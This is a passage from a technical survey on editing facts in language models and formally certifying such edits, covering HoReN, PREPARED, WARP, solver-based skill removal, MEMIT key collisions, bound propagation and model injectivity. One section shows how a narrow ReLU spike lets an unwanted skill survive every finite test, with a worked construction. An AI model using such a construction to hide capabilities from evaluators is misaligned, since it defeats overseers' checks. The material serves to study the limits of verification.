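$$F(q)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_i}, \qquad E(q)=\tfrac12\lVert q\rVert^2-F(q)$$

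The gradient of *F* is exactly *T*(*q*), and *F* is convex, so it never falls below its tangent. Writing *q*′ for *T*(*q*), this gives *F*(*q*′) − *F*(*q*) ≥ *q*′·(*q*′ − *q*), and therefore

$$E(q')-E(q) \;\le\; \tfrac12\lVert q'\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert q\rVert^2-q'\cdot(q'-q) \;=\; -\tfrac12\lVert q'-q\rVert^2$$

So every step lowers *E* unless the query has stopped moving. Since *E* has a lower limit, the steps must shrink towards zero. The query also settles at a single point, though proving this takes a further argument. Wherever the query starts, that point is a weighted average of stored keys.

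The weights always add up to 1, even when a query resembles none of the keys. For example, the two keys could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a threshold of 0.85.

| Query | Cosine with (1, 0) at the start | After one damped step | After one undamped step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.82, 0.57) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.60 | −0.52 | 1.00 |

The damped step lifts the first query just over the threshold but leaves the second, which points away from both keys, far below it. One undamped step sends both queries to the first key. The second query goes there because the weights depend only on how its matches with the two keys compare, and (−0.6, −0.8) matches (1, 0) slightly better than it matches (0, 1).

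In principle, a query could settle at an average of several keys that matches none of them. In experiments, though, unrelated prompts were captured. The score for leaving them alone fell from about 0.95 with two damped steps to about 0.6 with four and about 0.07 with eight or more.

The theorem does not show that HoReN's single damped step is safe, and Fang, Xie and Ran list this gap among the method's limitations. They also prove that at least one of the first *M* undamped iterates would move by at most 2/√*M* in the next step. For *M* = 1 this limit is 2, the largest possible distance between two unit vectors, so it rules nothing out. The 6.4-degree limit is more useful because it confines every match to a slightly wider cone around a stored key.

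### Fifty thousand edits

Fang, Xie and Ran made 50,000 consecutive zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B. Scores stayed above 0.99 on edited prompts and above 0.91 on paraphrases. AlphaEdit was useless on the same model by 5,000 edits, and GRACE never scored above about 0.06 on paraphrases in runs of up to 10,000 edits.

HoReN's score for unrelated prompts fell from 1.00 to 0.89 over the 50,000 edits. This score is the average share of output tokens that match the unedited model's. HoReN changes nothing outside its cones, so only prompts that wrongly entered a cone could have lowered the score. Each prompt's share can fall at most from 1 to 0, so at least 11% of the unrelated prompts must have wrongly entered a cone.

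Fang, Xie and Ran argue that the method is stable because new entries do not move existing boundaries. But each new entry adds its own cone, which can catch prompts that no earlier cone caught. Each new entry also contributes to the weighted average, so it can slightly change which queries reach the older keys.

### Benchmarks with easy unrelated prompts

The zsRE results make preservation look easier than it is, because the benchmark's unrelated prompts come from a separate collection of search questions and rarely resemble the edit. For example, the unrelated prompt for an edit about which continent Berkner Island is on is a question about who gets the golden boot in a tie. Yang and colleagues also took their unrelated questions from zsRE, which helps explain why GRACE scored 1.000 on them after 1,000 edits.

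CounterFact is harder, since it pairs "The twin city of Cologne is" with "The twin city of London is". Rizwan and colleagues measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In zsRE, the average overlap with the edit was 0.40 for paraphrases and 0.09 for unrelated prompts. In CounterFact, it was 0.40 and 0.43. A method that only detected shared words would therefore do well on zsRE and fail on CounterFact.

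Fang, Xie and Ran tested HoReN on WikiBigEdit, a dataset built from Wikidata, but not on CounterFact. WikiBigEdit's prompts for detecting unintended changes share subjects with the edits and ask about related properties. On Llama 3.1 8B, HoReN's score for leaving the answers to these prompts unchanged was 0.68 after 500 edits and 0.63 after 3,000. By the same reasoning as before, at least 37% of these prompts fell inside a cone after only 3,000 edits.

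## What has been certified on transformers so far?

GRACE and AlphaEdit preserve old behaviour by design, so the edited model doesn't need to be checked with a prover. Proving that an edited transformer gives the right new output throughout a region is harder. Researchers have done this for very small transformers and for the last layers of BERT, a transformer that classifies text. None of the results below concerns a fact edit in a model that generates text.

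### Repairing BERT's last layer over small boxes

Tao and Thakur's tool, PREPARED, repairs a network over a box of inputs by solving a linear program. It writes the bounds on a layer's output in terms of weights that it has not chosen yet. Suppose one input *x* to the edited layer can lie anywhere from 1 to 3, and the tool must choose its weight *w*. The largest value of *wx* is 3*w* if *w* is positive and *w* if it is negative. In both cases, *u* is a valid upper bound if

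$$u \ge w \qquad\text{and}\qquad u \ge 3w$$

Both conditions are linear in *w*, and lower bounds work the same way. Adding up the bounds for all inputs gives exact limits on each neuron in the layer.

At the next step, the upper bound on a ReLU neuron's output is still exact, but the tool loosens the lower bound by replacing it with a fixed fraction of the input's lower bound. Editing the weights in the layer after that would require multiplying unknown weights by unknown bounds, which is not linear, so the tool keeps the weights of later layers fixed and changes only the biases.

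In a 2024 experiment, Tao and Thakur repaired a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The region for each sentence was a box around its input embeddings, in which every coordinate could change by up to ε. They tracked this box through the model with DeepT, the verifier from *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), which can handle softmax and the dot products in attention. DeepT computed a second box at the last layer, containing every activation the first box can produce. PREPARED then found last-layer weights that give the right label throughout the second box. The proof therefore covers the feature map φ, which most activation guarantees leave out.

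| | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 66 | 26 |
| Certified before the edit | 60 | 24 or 25 (the paper gives both) |
| Certified after PREPARED | 66 | 26 |
| Certified after APRNN | 61 | 23 |
| Test accuracy after PREPARED (84.07% before) | 83.52% | 82.42% |
| Time for PREPARED | 981 s | 326 s |

PREPARED was the only method that certified every sentence, but nearly all of them already had a certificate before the edit. The test included only sentences that DeepT could handle at the given ε. The edit added six certificates at the smaller ε and one or two at the larger.

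Each box also probably contains only one sentence, because a second sentence's embeddings would have to match the first's to within ε in every coordinate. It cannot contain a sentence with a different number of tokens. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) describes this length restriction as a general limit of earlier verification methods for transformers, which handle only changes that preserve length, such as word substitutions.

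### Balls around the vectors before the classifier

Hsu and colleagues define the region at the edited layer itself. Their editor, WARP, changes the 768-by-768 dense layer just before the final classification layer. They tested it on BERT (110 million parameters) and DistilBERT, a smaller version with 66 million. The tasks were judging a sentence's sentiment (SST-2) and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE). The inputs to repair were adversarial examples, texts altered slightly to make a model misclassify them.

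WARP looks for a small weight change that satisfies two kinds of constraint. On each input to repair, the right label's logit must beat the others by at least 1. On each protected input, the old label must still win by at least 0.3. A nonlinear function σ sits between the edited layer and the logits, so these margins are not linear in the weight change Δ. WARP replaces σ with its tangent at the current weights:

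$$\sigma\big((W+\Delta)v+b\big) \;\approx\; \sigma(Wv+b) + \sigma'(Wv+b)\odot \Delta v$$

Here *v* is the activation entering the layer, *b* is the layer's bias, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The constraints are now linear, so minimising the squared size of the change is a convex quadratic program. WARP solves it, updates the weights, measures the true margins and repeats with new tangents. It stops when every input being repaired has a true margin of at least 1, which took four to six rounds.

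The guarantee for the repaired inputs is therefore exact, but it amounts to running the edited model on a list of inputs and checking the answers. The loop does not check the protected inputs this way, and they meet their constraint only up to the error of the tangent approximation. On SST-2, 2 of DistilBERT's 800 protected inputs and 14 of BERT's ended up slightly below the required margin, though all of them kept the right label.

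A third guarantee covers a ball around each repaired activation. Let *L* be the largest factor by which the edited matrix can stretch a vector, multiplied by the same factor for the classification matrix. Neither ReLU (used in DistilBERT) nor tanh (used in BERT) can increase distances. Moving *v* by a distance *d* therefore moves each logit by at most *Ld*, and the margin between two logits by at most 2*Ld*. The label cannot change within

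$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{2L}$$

(Hsu and colleagues' proof assumes that the whole margin moves by at most *Ld* and treats the 2 as a safety factor. With two classes whose weight vectors point in opposite directions, the margin can move by √2 times that, so the formula is right but has less to spare than they suggest.)

| | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, RTE | BERT, RTE |
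|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs repaired | 108 of 108 | 105 of 105 | 47 of 47 | 50 of 50 |
| Protected inputs with the full margin | 798 of 800 | 786 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Median certified radius | 0.211 | 0.016 | 0.305 | 0.028 |
| Accuracy on other inputs (100% just before) | 91.4% | 92.7% | 83.8% | 86.2% |

The last row shows how the repair affected other inputs. Hsu and colleagues tested held-out inputs that the model had classified correctly just before the repair. On SST-2, WARP fixed about a hundred sentences but made the model misclassify 7 to 9% of these inputs. On RTE, it made the model misclassify 14 to 16%.

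BERT's radii are much smaller than DistilBERT's. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the larger weight change that BERT needed, but the stretching factor of BERT's dense layer was already about six times DistilBERT's before the repair (13.4 compared with 2.2).

Protecting more inputs reduces the damage but also shrinks the certified balls. These are the results for DistilBERT on SST-2:

| Protected inputs | Accuracy on other inputs | Accuracy on new adversarial sentences | Median certified radius |
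|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% | 1.057 |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% | 0.305 |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% | 0.211 |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% | 0.138 |

The edit with the largest certified balls ruined the model. A certified radius measures only how stable the new answer is around the repaired activations, so an edit that pushes nearly every input towards one label can have a very large radius.

### Do real sentences fall inside the balls?

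Hsu and colleagues first tested the certified radii with random noise. They added 1,000 random vectors to each repaired activation, increased the maximum allowed length step by step, and recorded the length at which the label first changed. The median was 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT. For BERT, it was 400 times the radius on SST-2 and 250 times on RTE. They conclude that the repaired models are far more robust than the certificates guarantee.

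Random noise, however, is a weak attack in 768 dimensions. Among 1,000 random vectors, the one closest to the worst direction typically has only about 12% of its length in that direction. So even if the certified radius were exact and the layers roughly linear, random noise would first change the label at eight or nine times that radius. By this estimate, DistilBERT's certified radii are too small by a factor of about three, and BERT's by a factor of 30 to 50.

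Hsu and colleagues' test on real text is more informative. They took 1,207 adversarial SST-2 sentences that they had not used for the repair and measured the distance from each one's activation to the nearest repaired activation. For DistilBERT, the median distance was 36.9 times the certified radius, and only five sentences lay within 20 times the radius, so at most five (0.4%) can have been inside a certified ball. For BERT, every sentence lay more than 150 radii away, so none was inside one.

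The repair still helped with these sentences, raising DistilBERT's accuracy on them from about 22% to 69%, but almost all of the improvement was on sentences the proof does not cover. Accuracy was 88% for sentences 20 to 25 radii from a repaired activation and 47% for those more than 50 radii away, so distance in activation space evidently predicts whether a repair carries over to a new sentence.

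### Removing a skill for every token sequence

Uddin and colleagues proved their results about much smaller transformers, which they edited to remove one skill and keep another. Each skill follows a rule that a program can check, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Most harmful abilities have no such rule, which they name as a limit on what their method can certify.

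The paper's exact method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The method writes every weight as an exact fraction and splits each ReLU into its two linear cases. The solver then searches the region for an input on which the removed skill still works, and either finds one or proves that none exists. Each added neuron can double the number of case combinations, so the method is practical only for tiny models. It also cannot express softmax, so the transformer in this experiment uses threshold gates.

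Text adds a further choice, because each position in the input holds one of several tokens. When Uddin and colleagues encoded this choice as a yes-or-no variable for every token, the solver ran out of time at every model size. So they let each position hold any weighted average of the token embeddings. The set of these averages is called the convex hull. If three tokens have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is the triangle between them. A proof over the hull covers every real token, since each token's embedding is a point in the hull. But the claim must also hold at points such as (⅓, ⅓), which no token produces, so the proof can fail even when the claim is true for all real text.

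Certification succeeded for a transformer with two attention heads, eight coordinates per token and inputs of six tokens. Switching off one head and three feed-forward neurons provably removes the first skill on every possible input, even if each embedding coordinate shifts by up to 0.0156. The second skill provably remains intact under shifts of up to 0.0125, compared with 0.0344 before the edit. This is a guarantee about text, with 100% coverage, because the region contains every possible input.

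The method stops working soon after that size. In tests on the unedited model with one head, a proof that allowed small shifts took 230 seconds for six tokens. With eight tokens, the hull was too loose to settle the question. With 12 coordinates per token instead of eight, the solver exceeded its 300-second limit. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates per token.

The results also depended on the type of edit. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden activations, and Uddin and colleagues used the difference between two average activations as that vector. On one toy network, steering at a high strength lowered the certified radius of the skill they wanted to keep from 0.0996 to 0.0656, while switching off neurons left it unchanged. On a transformer, no steering strength removed one skill while preserving the other.

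### A standard transformer with softmax

For a transformer with ordinary softmax and normalisation, Uddin and colleagues switched to bound propagation, the looser method, which carries upper and lower limits through the layers. As a check, they ran both methods on a toy ReLU network and got the same radii.

The transformer has two layers, four heads and 64 coordinates per token. The region has 448 dimensions, or seven tokens' worth. The edit blocks attention at certain positions. Uddin and colleagues had looked for a set of heads and neurons that carried only the unwanted skill, but found none. They also attacked the edited model to find upper limits on the true radii.

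| Claim about the edited model | Certified radius | Radius at which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The first skill is gone | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| The second skill survives (first condition) | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| The second skill survives (second condition) | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

Preservation needs two conditions because the skill must still respond where it should and not respond where it should not. Uddin and colleagues call the region a ball, but their definition lets every coordinate move by the full radius, so it is a box in this report's terms.

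This region lies at the input embeddings instead of at the edited layer, so it is easy to check which texts fall inside. Even the smallest one-token swap moves the embedding by 2.94, which is about 324 times too far to stay inside the region.

A better prover would not close that gap. If 2.94 is an ordinary Euclidean length, at least one of the token's 64 coordinates must change by 0.37 or more. The attack breaks the removal claim when coordinates move by only 0.03, so the true radius is at least 12 times too small to include the nearest swap. The hull avoids this problem because it includes the tokens, but nobody has yet made it work on a model with softmax.

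### How an edit can pass every test

Uddin and colleagues' theorem that no finite set of deterministic tests can guarantee removal relies on a narrow spike between the tested inputs, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a model has one input *x* between 0 and 1, a positive output means that the unwanted skill is present, and a tester tries *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three ReLU neurons can add the function

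$$t(x) = \beta\big[\rho(x-(c-w)) - 2\rho(x-c) + \rho(x-(c+w))\big]$$

where ρ is the ReLU function. This is a spike of height β*w* centred at *c*, and it is exactly zero outside the interval from *c* − *w* to *c* + *w*. With *c* = 0.35, *w* = 0.04 and β = 100, the spike is 4 high and fits between the tests at 0.3 and 0.4. If the rest of the edited model outputs −2, every test gives −2 and the skill appears to be gone. Yet the output is positive for every *x* between 0.33 and 0.37.

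Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help. The spike leaves all those answers unchanged, so a deterministic tester runs the same tests and reaches the same verdict with or without it. A tester who picks inputs at random might hit the spike, but the chance may be very small. In the three cases that arose from ordinary training, the surviving skill occupied less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. A thousand random tests would miss a region of that size at least 99.8% of the time.

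The theorem does not cover methods that inspect the weights, such as the solver. It also matters less for typed text, because typed input cannot reach a spike that lies between token embeddings, and because testing every input is a proof when a model has few enough of them. For example, Uddin and colleagues' solver confirmed that a small transformer trained to add numbers was correct on all 625 of its possible inputs.

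### Certificates over a list of prompts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers larger models, including the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, but certifies much less. Each certificate records how far a copy of one transformer block deviates from the original on a fixed list of prompts, at most ten for TinyLlama. For an edit, the certificate records how often the model correctly answered or refused 24 prompts before and after the change. Shrinking one feed-forward block's output to a third raised the number of harmful requests refused from 0 to 3 out of 12. Measured separately, this edit moved the activations by up to 4.26 at that block and up to 42.23 at the final hidden state. A computer-checked theorem combines the errors of single blocks into a bound for the whole model, but it needs a limit on how much each block can magnify an error. Andric's computed limits are above 100,000 per block, so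 multiplying them over TinyLlama's 22 blocks gives a bound too large to be useful. Andric describes the certificates as empirical evidence about the listed prompts. Uddin and colleagues note that even a valid bound on how far the outputs moved would not show whether the unwanted skill is gone.

### The results side by side

| | Model | Region | Method | Text known to be inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
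| Tao and Thakur | 12-layer BERT | Boxes around input embeddings, ε up to 0.0005 | Bounds from DeepT, then a linear program for the last layer | The 66 and 26 chosen sentences |
| Hsu and colleagues | BERT and DistilBERT | Balls at the edited layer, median radius 0.016 to 0.305 | Quadratic program, then a limit on stretching | The repaired inputs, and at most 5 of 1,207 new sentences for DistilBERT on SST-2 |
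| Uddin and colleagues, exact | One block, 8 coordinates per token, threshold gates | Hull of all token embeddings, plus shifts of up to 0.0125 | SMT solver | Every possible six-token input |
| Uddin and colleagues, softmax | Two layers, 64 coordinates per token | Boxes around input embeddings, radius 0.0079 to 0.0098 | Bound propagation | No one-token variants of an input |
| Andric | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | None, only a list of prompts | Measurement | The 24 prompts used for the edit |

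## Which texts can be proved to fall inside a region?

Running the model once shows whether a single prompt's activation lies in a region, but a claim about many prompts at once needs an argument. The easiest argument uses the causal mask, which prevents later words from affecting activations at earlier token positions.

### Prompts that share an opening

Because of the mask, the subject key in a left-to-right model depends only on the text up to the last token of the subject's name. These three prompts have exactly the same subject key at every layer, provided that the tokenizer splits their shared opening in the same way:

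- "The twin city of Pittsburgh is"
- "The twin city of Pittsburgh is called"
- "The twin city of Pittsburgh has a population of"

These three keys are identical, so any region that contains one contains all three, even if the region is a single point. Such a region is certain to cover the "is called" text, but it is also certain to wrongly include the question about population, and shrinking the region can't exclude it.

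The mask does not help with the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Nothing comes before the name in this prompt, so the name's key differs from its key in the edited prompt, and an editor has to check it with a separate run. The result also applies to every other prompt that starts with "Pittsburgh", including those about the city's state or mayor.

A list of 1,000 openings takes 1,000 runs, and the result holds for every continuation of each opening. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an opening has about 10<sup>47</sup> continuations of ten tokens. The method works on a model of any size and needs no verifier. In a chatbot, though, the opening includes any system instructions and all earlier turns of the conversation, so a realistic list could be very long. The argument also does not apply to editors such as GRACE that act at the prompt's last token, or to models such as BERT that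 have no causal mask.

### Several facts with one key

Identical keys cause trouble when someone edits several facts about one subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured the average distance between keys in Qwen2.5 1.5B for 100 made-up facts about "John Smith" and for a matching set about 100 different people.

| Wording of the facts | Same subject | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
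| "[name]'s [relation] is" | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| "The name of the [relation] of [name] is" | 10.5 | 26.2 |

The zero follows from the mask. In the second wording, the relation comes before the name, so it changes the key. Each of these prompts asks about a different relation, so the 10.5 is not a distance between paraphrases.

A layer can give only one output for one key. If *n* facts share the key *k* and need the full changes *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>n</sub>*, MEMIT's formula gives

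$$\Delta k = \frac{ns}{1+ns}\cdot\frac{r_1+\dots+r_n}{n}, \qquad s = k^{\mathsf T}C_0^{-1}k$$

so the output moves by slightly less than the average of the changes. With *s* = 5, a single fact receives 5/6 of its change. Two facts receive 5/11 each, and with 100 facts each receives just under 1%.

MEMIT's success rate on the John Smith facts fell below 50% when Dong and colleagues edited ten at once. With all 100, it was 27 to 38% on four models, compared with 99 to 100% for 100 different people. Their fix, MEMIT-Merge, raised success to between 51 and 71% by fitting one value vector to all the facts about a subject. One vector can serve many questions because later layers also use the words after the name. For the same reason, the model may still answer another question about the subject correctly, even though that question is certain to fall inside the region.

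Edits made one after another also interfere. If two ROME edits have exactly the same key, the second has a propagation scalar of 1 at the first, so it completely replaces the first edit's output. The first fact survives only if the new value vector happens to preserve it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of damage with ROME, MEMIT and a related editor, PMET. In GPT-J, two keys for the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the earlier of two MEMIT edits succeeded much less often when the edits shared a subject than when their subjects differed. Standard tests rarely reveal the problem because CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject, compared with 4.9 in the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built.

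### From a set of texts to a set of activations

Forward propagation avoids the coverage problem by starting with the texts. It takes a list of the words allowed at each position, encloses their embeddings in a region, and computes bounds on everything the frozen layers can produce from that region. These bounds define the activation set *S*, so *S* contains the activation of every text the list allows, and a proof over *S* covers all of those texts.

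*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) uses sets of texts in which any word can be replaced with a synonym from its list. If ten words in a sentence each have eight synonyms, the set contains about 3.5 billion texts. For a few thousand texts, running the model on each one is simpler and also gives their exact activations.

The most basic way to compute the bounds is interval propagation, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Suppose one coordinate *x* of a word's embedding is 1 for "twin", 2 for "sister" and 3 for "partner". Two layers with two ReLU neurons each then compute the following.

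| Neuron | "twin" | "sister" | "partner" | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: *u* = ReLU(*x* + 1) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Layer 1: *v* = ReLU(5 − *x*) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Layer 2: *s* = ReLU(*u* + *v*) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 to 8 |
| Layer 2: *d* = ReLU(*u* − *v* + 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 to 4 |

The value of *s* is 6 for all three words, but its interval runs from 4 to 8. The intervals don't record that *u* is large exactly when *v* is small, so the method allows both to be 4 at once. If the edited model gives the right answer whenever *s* is at least 5, it is right for every word on the list, but a proof over the intervals fails. Another layer that adds two such neurons would double the width again.

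Loose bounds can also let unrelated prompts into the region. A prover could rule this out for a set of such prompts by propagating that set as well and checking that the two regions do not overlap.

### How many layers the bounds survive

Better verifiers store each bound as a linear formula in the input. In the example, *u* = *x* + 1 and *v* = 5 − *x*, so the upper and lower bounds on *u* + *v* are both exactly 6. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives such formulas for attention and tests them on small models that classify restaurant and business reviews. The tests let the embedding of one word move and search for the largest distance at which the method can still prove that the label stays the same. The table gives averages over ten reviews. Its last column is the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, which the true radius cannot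 exceed.

| Layers | Interval propagation | Linear formulas | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Adding a second layer shrinks the interval radius by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third shrinks it by a factor of about 300, while the linear radius shrinks by factors of about three and two. The distance in the last column barely changes, which suggests that most of the shrinkage comes from the bounds and not from the models. These proofs cover every layer up to the final label, but a bound on the feature map φ has to pass through the same kinds of layers.

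The products inside attention are hard to bound with linear formulas. If *q* and *k* each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *q* and also at most *k*. Shi and colleagues always use the same one of these bounds, which can be loose. For example, if the bound is *q*, then at *q* = 1 and *k* = 0 it is 1, although the product is 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents a verifier called BuFFeT, which instead uses a weighted average of the two bounds and searches for the best weight for each product.

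This made the certified radius up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models. The search averaged 16 minutes per task on one of the two datasets, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. Only one word could vary, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge that a ball around its embedding may contain few meaningful words. They suggest fitting a box around chosen words instead.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a more detailed kind of bound to GPT-2 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. The bound keeps the products in attention as exact quadratic formulas and uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. They let every embedding coordinate move by up to 0.001 and try to prove which token an attention head attends to most.

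| | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Interval propagation | 52.3% | 26.9% |
| No counterexample found by an attack | 72.7% | 78.1% |

The method comes close to the best possible result in the first block but falls 30 points short of the attack's limit in the second. Beyond the first block, it estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so its certificates there are not strict proofs. Attacks found no counterexample to any of the 450 certificates tested.

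In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested real paraphrases by enclosing five sentences of equal length in one region. This region was up to 3,500 times as wide as the small boxes they had used on the same model, BERT-tiny. Within the first block, they could still certify the most-attended token in 43 to 57% of cases for one attention head and 0 to 57% for the other.

How many layers a proof can cross depends heavily on how much text the starting region contains. Tao and Thakur's bounds crossed nearly all of a 12-layer BERT, but each box probably contained only one sentence. ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, and none of these results comes close to bounding a set of real phrasings through that many layers.

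### From a region back to its inputs

One can also start with the region *S* and ask which inputs lead into it. This set of inputs is called the preimage of *S*. *PREMAP* (2024) defines it within a bounded box *C* of inputs, as

$$f_C^{-1}(S)=\{x\in C : f(x)\in S\}$$

According to *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), computing this set exactly is intractable for neural networks. The paper instead finds one simpler set inside it and another that contains it. Suppose that *f* is a single ReLU neuron, *C* is the interval from −1 to 1, and *S* contains all outputs of at least 0.5. For any input *x* in *C*, the neuron's output is at least *x* and at most (*x* + 1)/2.

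- Where the lower line is at least 0.5, the output must be too. This gives an inner set, *x* ≥ 0.5, whose members certainly lead into *S*.
- Where the upper line is below 0.5, the output must be too. This leaves an outer set, *x* ≥ 0, and nothing outside it leads into *S*.

If a text's embeddings lie in the inner set, its activation is in *S*, which proves that the text is covered. A text whose embeddings lie outside the outer set has its activation outside *S*, so it cannot be a false entry. Inputs in the outer set but not the inner one, here from 0 to 0.5, remain undecided until the prover splits *C* into smaller boxes or finds better lines.

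The largest reported scale is still modest. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes outer sets and also uses the method to strengthen ordinary robustness proofs. Some of those proofs are for a model with 167,000 neurons, about half as many as GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers have for a single token position.

These methods also describe *S* by flat faces, so proving coverage would require replacing an activation ball with a flat-sided shape inside it. The largest cube inside a ball of radius ρ around a GPT-2 XL key extends only ρ/80 from the centre along each axis. The preimage is also a set of vectors, so someone would still have to find the token sequences in it.

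### Different prompts, different activations

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts produce different vectors at their last token, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. This theorem bears on the reverse problem for language models, but it may not solve it.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, if the activation function is real-analytic, as GELU is and ReLU is not. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that give them different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random weights make it nonzero with probability one. Gradient descent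 with ordinary step sizes cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps. It also holds for all pairs at once, because there are finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length.

Subject keys can be identical without contradicting this theorem, because activations at the last token depend on the whole prompt, while those at the subject's name usually depend on only part of it. The theorem also concerns the residual stream, so key vectors inside a feed-forward block can be identical, as they are in GPT-J's first layer for names with the same last token.

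When *S* is a single point, the theorem implies that an activation guarantee at the last token covers exactly one prompt and therefore no paraphrases. When *S* is a ball of positive radius around a prompt's activation, the theorem implies that the ball contains no other prompt's activation if the radius is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small the radius must be.

Measurements can put an upper limit on that size. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts and found no two equal. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Testing more prompts could only lower these minimum distances, so they do not establish a safe radius for untested text.

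Some long prompts must have activations close to each other. If all activations have norm at most *R*, at most (1 + 2*R*/*r*)<sup>*d*</sup> of them can be more than *r* apart in *d* dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has *d* = 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With *r* = *R*/10, the limit is about 10<sup>5416</sup>, and the number of possible prompts exceeds it at a length of roughly 1,060 tokens. Some prompts of that length must therefore have activations within *R*/10 of each other, although all their activations are different.

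*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) defines the margin *m* of a fixed list of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their activations. It proves that the activations stay distinct if each moves by less than *m*/2. This limit is exact, because two activations at distance *m* can meet if each moves by *m*/2. A ball of radius less than *m* around one prompt's activation contains no other activation from the list. If the ball is centered on the edited prompt's activation, it therefore excludes every unrelated prompt on the list, but it also excludes any paraphrases on the list.

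Rounding can break injectivity because it moves activations. Rounding every coordinate to a multiple of a fixed step keeps the activations distinct as long as the step is below *m*/√*d*. For *m* = 0.129 and *d* = 4,096 dimensions, this limit is about 0.002. Von Strauss found no collisions among his sampled prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits.

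### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Nikolaou and colleagues turn their theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the vector at every token position of one layer. SIPIT tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed vector, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, this takes at most *TV* attempts instead of *V<sup>T</sup>*. It tolerates errors in the observed vectors if each is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without a mistake, in 28 seconds each on average.

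SIPIT is fast because each position's vector identifies one token. An activation ball constrains the vector at only one position, not the vectors at earlier positions, so a search cannot determine the tokens one by one. Most points in the ball may also not correspond to any prompt, so there would be no text to recover from them.

An exhaustive search still works when only one token is unknown. To find every one-token name whose key lies in the ball when the name follows "The twin city of", someone can run the model with each of 50,000 tokens in that position and measure each key's distance from the ball's center. This gives a complete list for that opening, including any false entries. Two unknown tokens would take 2.5 billion runs, and three would take 125 trillion.

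## How many of the intended prompts fall inside?

Exhaustive search works for only one or two unknown tokens, so researchers estimate coverage from samples. They change a prompt, mainly by rewording it, translating it, or adding text before it, then run the model and check where the activation lands or whether the edit still works.

### Boxes around sentence vectors

The most direct counts come from text classifiers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied filters that recognise one kind of question: whether the user is talking to a robot in one dataset, and medical queries in the other. A frozen sentence encoder with 22 million parameters turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 30 inputs and about 4,200 parameters then classifies it. The encoder corresponds to the feature map φ, and the regions lie at the classifier's input.

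The study uses three measures:

- Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right label at every point.
- Generalisability is the share of a set of new sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region. It estimates coverage.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. It detects false entries, but counts regions instead of sentences.

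Casadio and colleagues drew a small cube around each training sentence and another ten times as wide. They drew other boxes based on meaning instead of distance. They altered a few words of each robot question in six ways and drew the smallest box containing the original and its variants. They did the same for each medical query, using variants from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. Finally, they drew one box around all the training sentences of the wanted class and shrank it until it contained none from the other class.

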